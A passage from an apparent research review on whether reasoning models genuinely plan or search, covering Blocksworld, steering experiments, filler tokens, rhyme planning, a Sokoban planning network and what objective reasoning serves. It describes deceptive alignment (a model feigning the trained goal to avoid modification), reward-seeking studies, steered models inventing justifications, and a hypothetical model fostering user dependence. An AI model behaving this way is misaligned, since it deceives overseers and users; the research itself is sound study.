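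The lengths of the other 13 plans suggest what method Gemini used. A model that took every tower apart completely and then built the goal tower from the blocks on the table would need about $11N$ actions to dismantle $N$ towers averaging 6.5 blocks, the middle of the range used, and $4N - 2$ to build the goal tower. For 24 towers, the total is 358 actions. Gemini used 356, and the optimum was 264. All 13 plans are within about 11% of this estimate. A method that dismantled slightly less would give similar lengths, so they don't identify the method exactly. But Corrêa and colleagues report in their revision that models reasoning about Blocksworld often unstack everything onto the table and then build.

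The interleaved problems don't have deadlocks either, since under the formula for their shortest plans, each block moves at most once. Gupta and Nau's rule would solve them optimally. So on most of them, Gemini lacked either a better recipe or a comparison between its recipe and another one. It found an optimal plan on five problems, including one with 72 towers, and may have compared approaches there. Its instructions required only a correct plan, though the example they included was optimal, so it had little reason to look for a shorter one.

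### When the recipe isn't obvious

Training text probably contains many Blocksworld solutions. To make recall less useful, Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the problems as operations on a graph, with nodes to detach and attach instead of blocks to lift. In the series where the height of the towers, their width and the number of goal blocks all increase together, Gemini solved 14 of 33 problems optimally in this form, compared with 16 in the original. Gemini therefore didn't need the word "block" to solve these problems. But the new wording still describes a root, leaves and parents, so the tower structure is fairly easy to recognise and a recipe for clearing branches carries over directly.

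Random names hide more, and models seem to work differently on problems that use them. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes traces by QwQ and a DeepSeek model on disguised Blocksworld. The models start by comparing the initial state with the goal. They then alternate between working backwards from the goal and trying out actions to see the results, which takes up about the first half of a trace. Next they build a plan, check it, and rebuild it when they find a conflict. These observations come from reading traces by hand, but they fit the criteria for alternatives, lookahead and backtracking much better than Gemini's summary does.

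When Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names with meaningless strings, Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote many more reasoning tokens and solved more Blocksworld tasks (28 instead of 21). The model may have used the extra tokens to search or just to keep track of the strings. In either case, two valid plans for formally the same problem can come from quite different processes, and both pass the checker.

Following a recipe might count as search on Wentworth's broad definition, since Gemini turns "build this tower" into the smaller goals of clearing one block after another. But the definition also requires the process to work for many kinds of goal, and a recipe for stacking blocks doesn't help with pushing boxes.

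### Two planning abilities

Planning may also involve separate skills that a single score combines. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Some are about single steps, such as which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others are about everything that could happen, such as whether a fact can ever become true or which facts must hold at some point in every successful plan.

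The researchers compared statistical models of the answers. The one they preferred gives each language model $i$ two abilities, $\theta_{i1}$ and $\theta_{i2}$, and each question $j$ two difficulties, $b_{j1}$ and $b_{j2}$. The probability of a correct answer is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \cdot \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Because the two factors are multiplied, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. A language model with a 95% chance on the first factor and a 10% chance on the second answers correctly less than 10% of the time. The multiplied version fitted better than versions with one general ability or with two abilities added together.

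The first ability, which Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning, covers the questions about single steps. It rose steeply with model size and improved when models reasoned at length. The second, structural enumeration, covers the questions about what is reachable. It hardly changed with size, and long reasoning slightly lowered it. It fell further when the researchers had models keep files of states still to explore, states already visited and dead ends, much like the frontier in a textbook search.

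When Qwen3.5-27B was given the complete list of reachable states, its accuracy on questions about whether a fact could become true rose from 57% to 70%. When it had to write a program to produce the list itself, accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because it described the problem wrongly in code. The model was better at using the results of an exhaustive search than at carrying one out or programming one.

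The o1 preview had a similar weakness. When Valmeekam and colleagues changed 100 Blocksworld problems so that no plan could work, it recognised only 27 as impossible and wrote out a full plan for 54. A model can solve a planning problem by finding one plan that works, but to show that no plan works, it has to cover every possibility or find a general reason. A model that wanders, as Lu and colleagues describe, would have much more trouble with the second task.

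The models may still be searching, because a search can be far from exhaustive. Some questions about reachability also don't need a search. Adding an impossible demand to a Blocksworld goal creates a contradiction, such as a block that would have to be above itself, which a model can spot without trying any moves. Huang and colleagues tested models with at most 27 billion parameters, and they expressly leave open whether much larger ones do better.

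Their result suggests one reason planning scores can rise without more searching. A model that makes fewer mistakes on single steps will carry out a long recipe more reliably, and in Blocksworld, following a recipe correctly is enough to produce a valid plan.

### What a plan shows about each criterion

A valid plan is weak evidence that a model considered alternatives or backtracked, since following a recipe requires neither. It is somewhat better evidence of scoring and lookahead, but still not strong evidence. GPT-5 and other models can write plans of more than 500 steps in which every action is legal. To do this, they must either track how each action changes the situation or follow a recipe that keeps the actions legal. Tracking these changes counts as lookahead only if the model does it before settling on an action. Similarly, a plan that reaches the goal may have passed the model's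 own test, or the model may have followed a recipe that made such a test unnecessary.

A plan doesn't show decisive use. Chen and colleagues had to delete parts of the reasoning to study it in four-in-a-row. A valid plan shows only that the model's output met the goal in the end, not that the model kept a fixed target, because the benchmark supplies the goal and the checker holds it constant. A short plan doesn't prove that the model was trying to make it short, because Gupta and Nau's rule produces shortest plans without measuring their length.

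Benchmarks could provide better evidence of whether a model searches if they used problems where known recipes fail, such as Blocksworld with many overlapping deadlocks. Bohnet and colleagues could ask for the shortest plan and compare the model's plans with those of a program that breaks deadlocks arbitrarily. If the model's plans were consistently shorter, it would have to be choosing well among the blocks it could move first, either by comparing them or by using a better rule than the program's. Full traces would help distinguish these explanations by showing any comparisons the model wrote out.

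## Is the decision made in the written words or in the activations?

A model may choose an option before it writes anything. It may also compare several options in its activations, the numbers it computes internally for every token, and write out only the one it chooses. Researchers have therefore tested whether the written words cause the choice and whether a model can plan without writing anything.

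### A choice that shows before the reasoning starts

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for early decisions in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each prompt contained a user's request and a list of tools (functions the model could call, such as a weather lookup). The model had to either call a tool or reply in words. The researchers recorded the model's activations just before it wrote the first token of its reasoning, and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from them whether the model would end up calling a tool.

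Given one random example that ended in a tool call and one that didn't, the probe scored the first higher more than 90% of the time for both models on both benchmarks, and more than 95% of the time in three of the four combinations. Its predictions got worse about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then became almost perfect by the end. The verdict before the reasoning matched the verdict at the end in over 80% of cases.

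This doesn't show that the model had already decided. Many of the requests have an obvious answer, and a person who sees a question about the weather and a weather tool can predict the call too. The probe may only be detecting how well the tools fit the request, and the model may decide later. With 80% agreement, the reasoning could also still change the outcome in up to a fifth of cases. Two unrelated yes-or-no verdicts would agree about half the time by chance if each were split roughly evenly.

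To test for a causal effect, Esakkiraja and colleagues changed the activations directly, a method called steering. They took the average activation before reasoning that ended in a tool call, $\mu_+$, and subtracted the average before reasoning that didn't, $\mu_-$. They then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activation $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer:

$$\mathbf{v} = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

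A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative one pushes it away. The abstract reports that steering reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strongest setting, with reasoning on, the range was 11% to 79%. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

The traces often gave reasons for the new decision. In one example, the user asks the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen wrote that no function could play audio, and declined. With steering, it also wrote that the tool didn't match the request, but then added "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and called the tool. Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered traces. On one benchmark, they agreed on a label for 58 of the cases in which steering had made Qwen call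 a tool, and labelled 53 of these as inventing facts or intentions to justify the call. When steering had instead stopped Qwen from calling a tool, they agreed on 27 cases, and labelled 18 as long hesitation and none as invention.

Someone who read only the "Baby Shark" trace would think the reasoning had led to the call, and wouldn't know the model had been steered. But the steering stayed on while the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't isolate what was in the activations before the first word. The vector may have influenced each sentence a little, and the sentences may then have produced the call.

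One result suggests that the written reasoning helped determine the decisions. The strongest steering reversed 26% to 62% of Qwen's decisions with reasoning on, but only 18% to 29% with it off. If the text were just a commentary on a finished decision, removing it should have made little difference. However, the gap may also arise because a longer output gives the steering more tokens to act on. Steering only up to the first token of the reasoning would help separate these explanations.

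The text had some influence in four-in-a-row too, where deleting all the text about the chosen move often changed the move. But the Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

### Traces that help without making sense

Written reasoning could also improve answers for a reason unrelated to its content. Each extra token, whatever it is, gives the network another round of computation before the answer. To test this, researchers replace the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots.

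The first tests on commercial language models found no benefit from filler tokens. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau and Merrill, 2024) showed that networks can learn to use filler dots to solve two hard algorithmic problems that they couldn't solve without them, but the training was difficult and needed very specific supervision. Newer models benefit without such training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, when forced to answer relatively easy competition problems immediately, got 45% right without filler and 51% with it.

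In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied two models with public weights, so they could look at what happens inside the models during the filler dots. On systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 got 31% right when it answered at once and 61% with filler. Kimi K2's score rose from 18% to 36%.

In another task, the models had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The researchers translated the activations at each dot into the tokens those activations most favoured. The first number appeared early in the row of dots, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When a model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

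To check that the model used these hidden values, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored activations for the dots from one question into a run on another. On a simpler addition task, this raised the first question's answer from about the 96th most likely to the 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The activations for the dots therefore held information that affected the answer but that a reader couldn't see in the text.

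Models can also produce filler themselves. When Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, not to reason in words and showed it examples with filler, it usually wrote its own. Its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 46% when the filler was counting.

Traces that look like reasoning can also work without being about the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. One group learned from the solutions alone. A second learned from solutions preceded by a written record of an A* search, in which each line opens or closes a square. A third learned from the same solutions, but each was paired with the search record of a different maze.

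| Training text | Mazes solved | Correct solutions with a valid search record |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | Not applicable |
| Solutions with their own search records | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Solutions with swapped search records | 83.3% | 0.0% |

Networks did much better when they wrote a search record, but it made almost no difference whether the record was for the right maze. Networks trained on a mixture of correct and swapped records did worse than those trained on only one kind. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the text matters more than its meaning.

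They then trained the networks further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions, much as DeepSeek-R1's training did. On cave-like mazes with loops, the accuracy of a network that had learned from correct records rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct solutions that came after a valid record fell from 81% to 43%. Rewarding correct answers can therefore improve the answers while making the text a less accurate account of a search.

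These results show that a network can use text in this way, but not that large reasoning models do. The networks in the third group couldn't have learned to rely on the records' content, because the records always described another maze. Gandhi and colleagues got a different result in Countdown, where priming Llama with placeholder tokens didn't help but priming it with examples of checking and backtracking did. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that the link between correct answers and valid traces was weaker on harder problems. On synthetic school mathematics problems, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace at 15 operations, and 31.6% did at 23.

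### A warning against reading traces as thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue from results like these, in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, that researchers should stop looking for human-readable meaning in traces. They point out that when a model writes "aha", the only change at the next step is one more token in the context, whereas a person who says it has usually just realised something. Models have learned from large amounts of human writing, so they would produce such phrases even if the phrases did nothing.

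Kambhampati and colleagues also think the readable style is harmful. In one of their experiments, people who saw a model's trace, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept its answer even when the answer was wrong. In another, R1's long traces were the most useful for training smaller models, but people rated them the least interpretable.

They suggest that a trace may work like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more probable, and that it doesn't have to make sense to a person. In the Quanta essay, Kambhampati compares this to mumbling words to jog one's memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view in the same essay, saying the company's model "is reasoning like a human would".

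The argument about "aha" is weaker than it looks, because one token can redirect everything that follows, as the word "not" does in an instruction. The maze experiments are better support, but they show only that a sensible-looking trace may have little to do with the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may be interpretable as reasoning, but say this may be accidental and users shouldn't rely on it. Their criticism doesn't extend to research into how the tokens help the model itself, which could settle whether a written evaluation decides a choice.

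### Why long reasoning may need the words

The best reason to think that the written steps matter is that only a written token can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, a limit that *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out. Suppose a network has 60 layers, and each step that depends on the previous one takes three layers. The network can then do at most 20 steps in a row before it has to write something down. If it writes the twentieth result as a number, it can read the number and continue from there. Writing a thousand dots would only let it do more calculations side by side, because a dot doesn't carry the twentieth result back to the first layer.

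Brauer and colleagues' findings on DeepSeek V3 are consistent with this. When the model solved equations over a row of dots, the intermediate values formed in the same order of layers as when it answered at once, but were spread over more positions. When it wrote its steps out, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. On that task, the model seems to have been working out the answer as it wrote, rather than describing a finished calculation. But DeepSeek V3 isn't a reasoning model, and the examples in its prompt had taught it a fixed format, so the same might not be true of long, untidy traces.

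In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler helped Qwen3-235B on a task that involved counting variables, but the model's accuracy on an arithmetic task stayed near 0% with every kind of filler. The gains from filler never matched those from ordinary written reasoning.

This is compatible with the early decisions that Esakkiraja and colleagues found. Matching a request to a tool probably takes few dependent steps, so a network can do it before writing anything. It can't work out all of a long proof that early. But the argument from layers shows only that long reasoning has to use the text to carry information, not that the network uses the tokens in the sense a reader would take from them.

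### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

If a network can do some work without writing it down, that work could include planning. Researchers test for this latent planning with rhyming couplets, because a poet who wants a good rhyme has to prepare for it. A common test prompt gives the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A model could write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads to it.

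*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts et al., 2025) turns this difference into a test with two conditions. The test uses features, which are patterns of activation that each represent a particular word or idea.

- Future-token encoding: while the model is writing an earlier word, a feature is active that promotes a word it will write later, such as "rabbit".
- Precursor influence: suppressing the feature at that earlier point changes the next word and at least one word on the way, and the later word no longer appears.

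A feature counts as planning if it satisfies both conditions, and as improvisation if it affects "rabbit" only just before the model writes it. The second condition is necessary because a network can hold information about a later word without using it.

Earlier work by Anthropic found planning of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Nainani and colleagues describe it, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the end of a couplet's first line. The model normally ended the couplet with "like a starving rabbit", but when researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended with "a powerful habit". Two candidates were therefore available before the second line began, though this doesn't show how the model chose between them.

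Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, also produced a rhyme for the carrot line, but no feature met both conditions. Features for the sound of the ending and for the theme of compulsion seem to have combined only at the last word. The same model did plan when writing some short programs. When it had to sort a list by the second element of each entry, which Python numbers as 1, it wrote a comma partly because a feature for the later "1" was active. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test.

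*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). The simplest test uses the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" will follow. Qwen-3 14B usually got this right, and it became less likely to write "an" when the researchers switched off its features for the later word. Models with 4 or 8 billion parameters had some of the same mechanisms but used them less reliably.

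Couplets were harder for the models. Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen models towards a new rhyme at the end of the first line, and the larger ones often ended the second line with it. The words in between also changed, but they led to the new rhyme no better than the old ones did. The models had planned forward to the rhyme, but not backward from it to the words before it. This also shows a weakness in the test by Nainani and colleagues, which requires only that some of the words in between change, not that they change in a useful way. Some features in the larger Qwen models helped to set up short phrases such as "in the night", so these models may be able to plan over a few words.

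*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested more model families by examining activations at the line break in a rhyming couplet. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, probes could read the coming rhyme from these activations. Ma and Rui then replaced them with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line took the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. The swap had almost no effect in all the other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which kept attending to the last word of the first line instead.

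| Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Couplet | Plans: the rhyme word affects the line before it |
| Gemma-2-2B | Couplet | Improvises |
| Gemma-2-2B | Short programs | Plans in some cases |
| Qwen-3 14B | "a" or "an" | Plans forward and backward |
| Qwen-3 14B | Couplet | Plans forward, with little sign of backward planning |
| Gemma-3-27B | Couplet | Uses rhyme information stored at the line break |
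| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Couplet | Store the information there but don't use it |

The result for Gemma-3-27B comes from only five pairs of prompts, and it shows that the model carries the rhyme forward, not that it builds a line to fit the rhyme. Size isn't the only factor, since the largest model tested didn't pass. The plans in all these tests cover only a phrase or a single line. None of the tests requires the model to score several candidates, so passing them is evidence of something like lookahead and decisive use, but not of search.

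### Changing an answer without words

Some experimental models, called latent reasoning models, reason without text by running their activations through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, by Jasmine Cui and Charles Ye, examines Huginn, a latent reasoning model with 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn's designers trained it to answer after any number of passes, so the researchers could see its preferred answer after each pass.

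Cui and Ye gave the model 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each. In one, the model was told that starfish aren't fish, despite the name, and had to choose what they are. Its probabilities for the four options started out roughly even, moved towards "fish", and then switched to "echinoderm". They count a case as backtracking if one answer leads for at least three steps in a row, and a different answer later does the same and becomes the final answer. The model backtracked in 32% of cases and was more accurate in those than in the rest.

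When the model backtracked, the answer it abandoned was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time, compared with about a third expected by chance. The model settled sooner when the researchers replaced the wrong options with obviously unrelated ones, and it never settled when they removed the right answer.

This is a much weaker kind of backtracking than the six criteria describe. The question supplies the four candidate answers, and the recordings show the leading candidate changing, but they don't show the model returning to an earlier point to try another line of reasoning. A calculation that gradually corrects a rough first guess could produce the same curves. The model also switched to a wrong answer in 48% of its backtracks. Still, it considered several options, changed which one it ranked first, and took longer when the options were harder to tell apart, without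 producing any text that a monitor could read.

### Planning inside game-playing networks

Clearer evidence of unwritten planning comes from networks that play games. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. The network can also choose a move without the search program, in a single pass over the board position. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied the network on difficult tactical positions and found that information about later moves affected its choice of the first. Some parts of the network passed information from the square where the third move would land to the square where the first move would land.

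The experiment followed one line of play at a time and didn't test whether the network compares several, so it is evidence of lookahead but not of search. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), habits that the network learned in training can override lookahead, so lookahead doesn't always decide the move.

FAR AI, an AI safety research group, has mapped a smaller network in much more detail. The network has 1.28 million parameters and learned to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban through reinforcement learning, with no built-in search or model of the game. The trained agent sometimes walks in circles before its first push, which gives the network more time to compute. It also solves more levels when researchers let it process the starting position several times before moving.

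*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows where this network keeps its plan. Part of the network's memory is a stack of grids laid out like the board. On one grid, a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box there to the right, and other grids stand for other directions. Erasing the memory in these direction grids cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the network's other grids. Editing the values in the grids for box and agent movements made the agent take a different action 88% of the time.

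They also worked out how the network builds the plan:

1. It marks the first few squares of possible paths, starting both from the boxes and from the targets.
2. It extends the paths square by square. The weights that do this encode where a box would end up after a push, so they contain part of a model of the game.
3. If a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, and another path can form.
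4. If two paths for the same box compete, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the network's activations at first, but one soon took over. When the researchers removed the connections that let the routes suppress each other, both stayed active. The network therefore represents alternative routes, computes where pushes lead, drops bad paths, and selects between routes by activation strength. It builds the routes piece by piece, much as Wentworth describes, rather than generating complete plans and rating each one.

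Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a real example of a mesa-optimizer, which was only a theoretical possibility when Hubinger and colleagues defined the term in 2019. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they say more cautiously that they found "sort of a value function", and what objective the network has is debatable. But the planning is well established. The network produces no text, and training rewarded it only for results in the game, yet it developed a process that meets most of the six criteria. Nobody has mapped a comparable process in a large language model, where the same kind of analysis would be far harder.

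### What a trace without search leaves open

A trace that goes straight to the answer can still come from a model that searched. Before writing the short solution to 2, 8, 12 and 13 in the Game of 24, a network could have checked many of the 36 first moves in parallel within a few layers, then written down only the one that worked. The limit on dependent steps wouldn't prevent this, because it restricts the depth of an unwritten search, not how many options it can cover at once. The model could also have chosen a target such as 8 × 3 in advance and written steps that lead to it, as Haiku did with "rabbit".

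Such a trace is better evidence against a long search in which each step depends on the last. If a problem takes hundreds of these steps, an ordinary language model can't do them all between two tokens. If it still finds the answer, either it used a method that needs less depth, such as recalling the answer or following a recipe, or its text carried results that a reader wouldn't recognise. The second possibility is plausible, since the maze networks with swapped records described one maze in their text while solving another. This limit doesn't apply to a latent reasoning model, which can keep rerunning its layers.

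An experimenter can find out which case applies by making the model answer the same problems without writing any reasoning. If it does almost as well, any searching it does could be happening in the activations, so a trace without a search is weak evidence that none took place. If its accuracy drops sharply, the model needs the text, and a long search should leave at least some of its intermediate results there. Claude Opus 4.5 answered about half of a set of relatively easy competition problems with no written reasoning, so on problems like those, a trace without a search is weak evidence.

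## What objective is the reasoning scored against, and does it stay fixed?

A model that compares options, whether in words or in its activations, has to score them against some objective. In the Game of 24, the rules of the puzzle set that objective. In most tasks people give reasoning models, several objectives would favour the same answer, so a good answer doesn't show which one the model used. Which one it used matters for the fixed-target criterion, because some of these objectives change with every prompt and others could last as long as the model does.

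### Four candidates

Suppose a user asks for a function that turns Roman numerals into ordinary numbers, and includes tests for II, VI and X. An invented trace might run:

> The tests check II, VI and X. If I add up the letters, VI gives 5 + 1 = 6 and all three pass. But then IV also comes out as 6, and it should be 4. I could store the three answers in a table, which would be certain to pass the tests. No, I'll subtract a letter when a larger one follows it, so IV gives 5 − 1 = 4.

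The trace considers three programs and picks the one that subtracts. At least four objectives could lie behind that choice:

- The task in the prompt: the program should convert Roman numerals correctly, including ones that aren't in the tests.
- A learned sense of what a correct or approved answer looks like: an internal rating, left behind by training, that is high for text resembling answers that succeeded.
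- The training reward: the score that a grader, meaning the automated process that marks outputs, would give.
- A lasting goal of the model's own: something it would pursue in every conversation. For the sake of an example, let the goal be that people rely on the model as much as possible.

Adding a fourth program, which sends each numeral to the model's own paid service and returns the reply, helps show where these differ.

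| Program | Task | Learned sense | Reward, if only the three tests count | Goal of being relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts where needed | High | High | Full | Fairly high, since the user will come back |
| Only adds | Low | Could be high if the code looks neat | Full | Low once the user finds the mistake |
| Stores three answers | Low | Probably low | Full | Low once the user finds out |
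| Calls the paid service | High if the service is accurate | Probably low | Full if the service is accurate | Highest, if the user accepts it |

Subtraction does well in every column, so the trace fits all four objectives. The remark about IV doesn't rule out the reward, even though none of the tests includes IV, because a model aiming for a grader's approval could write the same remark in case hidden tests include it.

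The reward shapes a model whatever the model's reasoning aims at. The training program computes it after a trace ends, so it is the objective of the reasoning only if the model represents what a grader would reward and chooses accordingly. A model could earn high rewards for years by pursuing only some other goal.

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, gives a simpler example of the same difficulty in an interview on the podcast AXRP. A model learns to solve small mazes that always have a green arrow at the exit. Someone then gives it bigger mazes with the arrow in the middle. The model may still be good at mazes but go to the arrow, because reaching the exit and reaching the arrow required the same moves throughout training.

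### A goal that arrives with the prompt

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) defines an optimizer as a system that has, among other things, an objective represented inside it. But what a reasoning model looks for depends on the prompt, which might ask for a good program or a rhyme. Readers of the paper have disagreed about whether such a system is a mesa-optimizer.

Some argue that a language model can count as an optimizer even if its objective is replaceable, because gradient descent does. The paper calls gradient descent an optimizer, although it has no objective of its own and will reduce any suitable loss function that a programmer supplies. They add that a model can still qualify if it often does things other than optimize, since people do as well.

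Their opponents reply that "gradient descent" can mean two things. The general method takes two inputs, the starting parameters $\theta$ and a loss function $o$, and could be written $G(\theta, o)$. An actual training run fixes the loss function at some particular $o^*$ and computes $G_{o^*}(\theta)$, which has one input. The 2019 paper discusses "the" objective of training and "the" objective of the trained model, which makes sense only for the version with one input. On this reading, the paper further assumes that a trained network will also have an unchanging objective, and a model that takes its objective from the prompt doesn't satisfy that assumption.

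The two sides are mostly describing different stretches of time. The prompt doesn't change during one trace, so the model can resemble $G_{o^*}$, but over a thousand conversations with different users it looks more like $G$. The wording of the definition favours the first group's reading because it doesn't specify how long the objective must last. The second group's reading better fits the concerns raised in the paper about what a trained model might pursue.

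Critics have also objected that the paper treats any search inside a model as if it chose the model's whole output. A network might run a small search as one step of its work, such as finding the best way to arrange a schedule, and the objective of that search would concern only the schedule. In the interview, Hubinger says that once a model selects things by some criterion, the criterion "has become an objective of sorts". That is true of the search, but the criterion isn't necessarily the objective of the whole model.

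Wentworth describes a search that calls itself on smaller problems. For example, someone planning a trip to Seattle adopts the subgoal of reaching Sacramento. Such subgoals are temporary, but the goal of the outermost search stays fixed. A reasoning model's tasks might likewise change under a fixed outer objective, such as doing what the user asks or getting a good mark. Or there may be no outer search, just a habit of starting on whatever the prompt describes.

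If a model still does well when people swap in a goal it hasn't seen before, it is probably working out how to reach that goal, which is good evidence of general search. But the better the prompt predicts what the model pursues, the less we need a lasting goal to explain its behaviour.

This weakens the case for a lasting goal but doesn't refute it. Hubinger describes a model whose goal is to reach the green arrow but which has learned that training rewards reaching the exit. It goes to the exit for now, so that training won't change its goal, and heads for the arrow later. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success on tasks becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, because obedience can be useful to a system with other aims. Evidence about the objective has to come from inside the model,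 or from situations where the candidate objectives would lead to different behaviour.

### A sense of being right

Reasoning models have an internal estimate of whether an answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied QwQ-32B and five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They split each reasoning trace wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new attempt, and had another model mark each attempt's answer right or wrong. Then they trained a probe to predict the mark from the reasoning model's activations at the end of the attempt.

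In most cases, the probes scored a right answer higher than a wrong one more than 70% of the time, and this rose to more than 90% for the largest Qwen model on AIME problems. Their confidence was also generally well calibrated, so about 80% of the answers that a probe rated 80% likely to be right were right. A probe could partly predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. Probes on a similar model without reasoning training did much worse, so training on long reasoning traces may strengthen the signal that the probes detect.

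If the model used one standard of correctness everywhere, a probe trained on one kind of problem should work on another. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on logic puzzles ranked right answers to mathematics problems above wrong ones 74% of the time, compared with 84% for a probe trained on mathematics. Its confidence was also much less well calibrated. On logic puzzles, a probe trained on mathematics scored 63%, compared with 67% for one trained on logic puzzles. The standard seems to be partly shared, but these probes can't show whether the gaps in performance come from a second standard or from a different way of storing the same one.

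Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the model acts on the estimate. They stopped its reasoning as soon as the probe was 85% confident in an answer, which saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. A 90% threshold saved 19% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. They conclude that the model has this information but doesn't fully use it.

Checking again at 85% confidence is wasteful only if brevity is part of the objective. If only the answer counts, the check is sensible because the extra tokens don't lower the score. DeepSeek-R1's reward for reasoning had no penalty for length, and this model learned by imitating R1.

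Better evidence that such an estimate has an effect comes from a much smaller model. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied DeepSeek's training recipe to Countdown. They could stop the model from verifying its answers by switching off as few as three attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another.

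Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a related signal, the chance that a trace will eventually succeed. This can differ from whether the current answer is correct. For example, a model that has just noticed that its program gets IV wrong has a good chance of succeeding, even though its current answer is wrong. The researchers found that fewer than 1% of the units in a layer were enough to predict success, and named these value neurons. Other units tracked changes in the prediction, peaking when the model made unexpected progress and dipping when it made a mistake.

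Xu and colleagues set the value neurons in a 7-billion-parameter model to zero, one early layer at a time. The model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75% to between 1% and 37%, depending on the layer. Factual recall, which they tested for only one layer, barely declined. Zeroing the same number of random units had almost no effect. The most important value neurons tended to be the same across three sets of problems, which again suggests a partly shared standard.

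The paper calls this causal evidence preliminary, and the deletion may have broken something more basic than the model's estimate of how well it was doing. A model that had lost only that estimate should choose worse and stop at the wrong time, but it should still solve plenty of easy problems rather than fall to 1%. The value neurons also overlap with units that have unusually large activations, and removing those could damage any calculation.

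Even a perfect reading of this signal wouldn't tell the candidates apart. If the reward $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then the expected reward from a partial trace $s_t$ is

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid s_t] = P(\text{the final answer is correct} \mid s_t)$$

as *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) points out. An estimate of being right and an estimate of being rewarded are the same number. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) makes practical use of this by estimating expected reward during training from the model's own activations. To find out whether a model cares about being right or about being rewarded, researchers need cases where a grader rewards something else.

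### Following the grader or the user

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such cases by changing what models believe about their graders. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the two styles are swapped. Both copies then received the same coding tasks, which didn't mention style.

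Let $f$ be a style, such as building a list in one compact expression instead of a loop. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a model uses $f$ after learning that the grader $G$ prefers it and a rival party $D$ prefers the alternative, the gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

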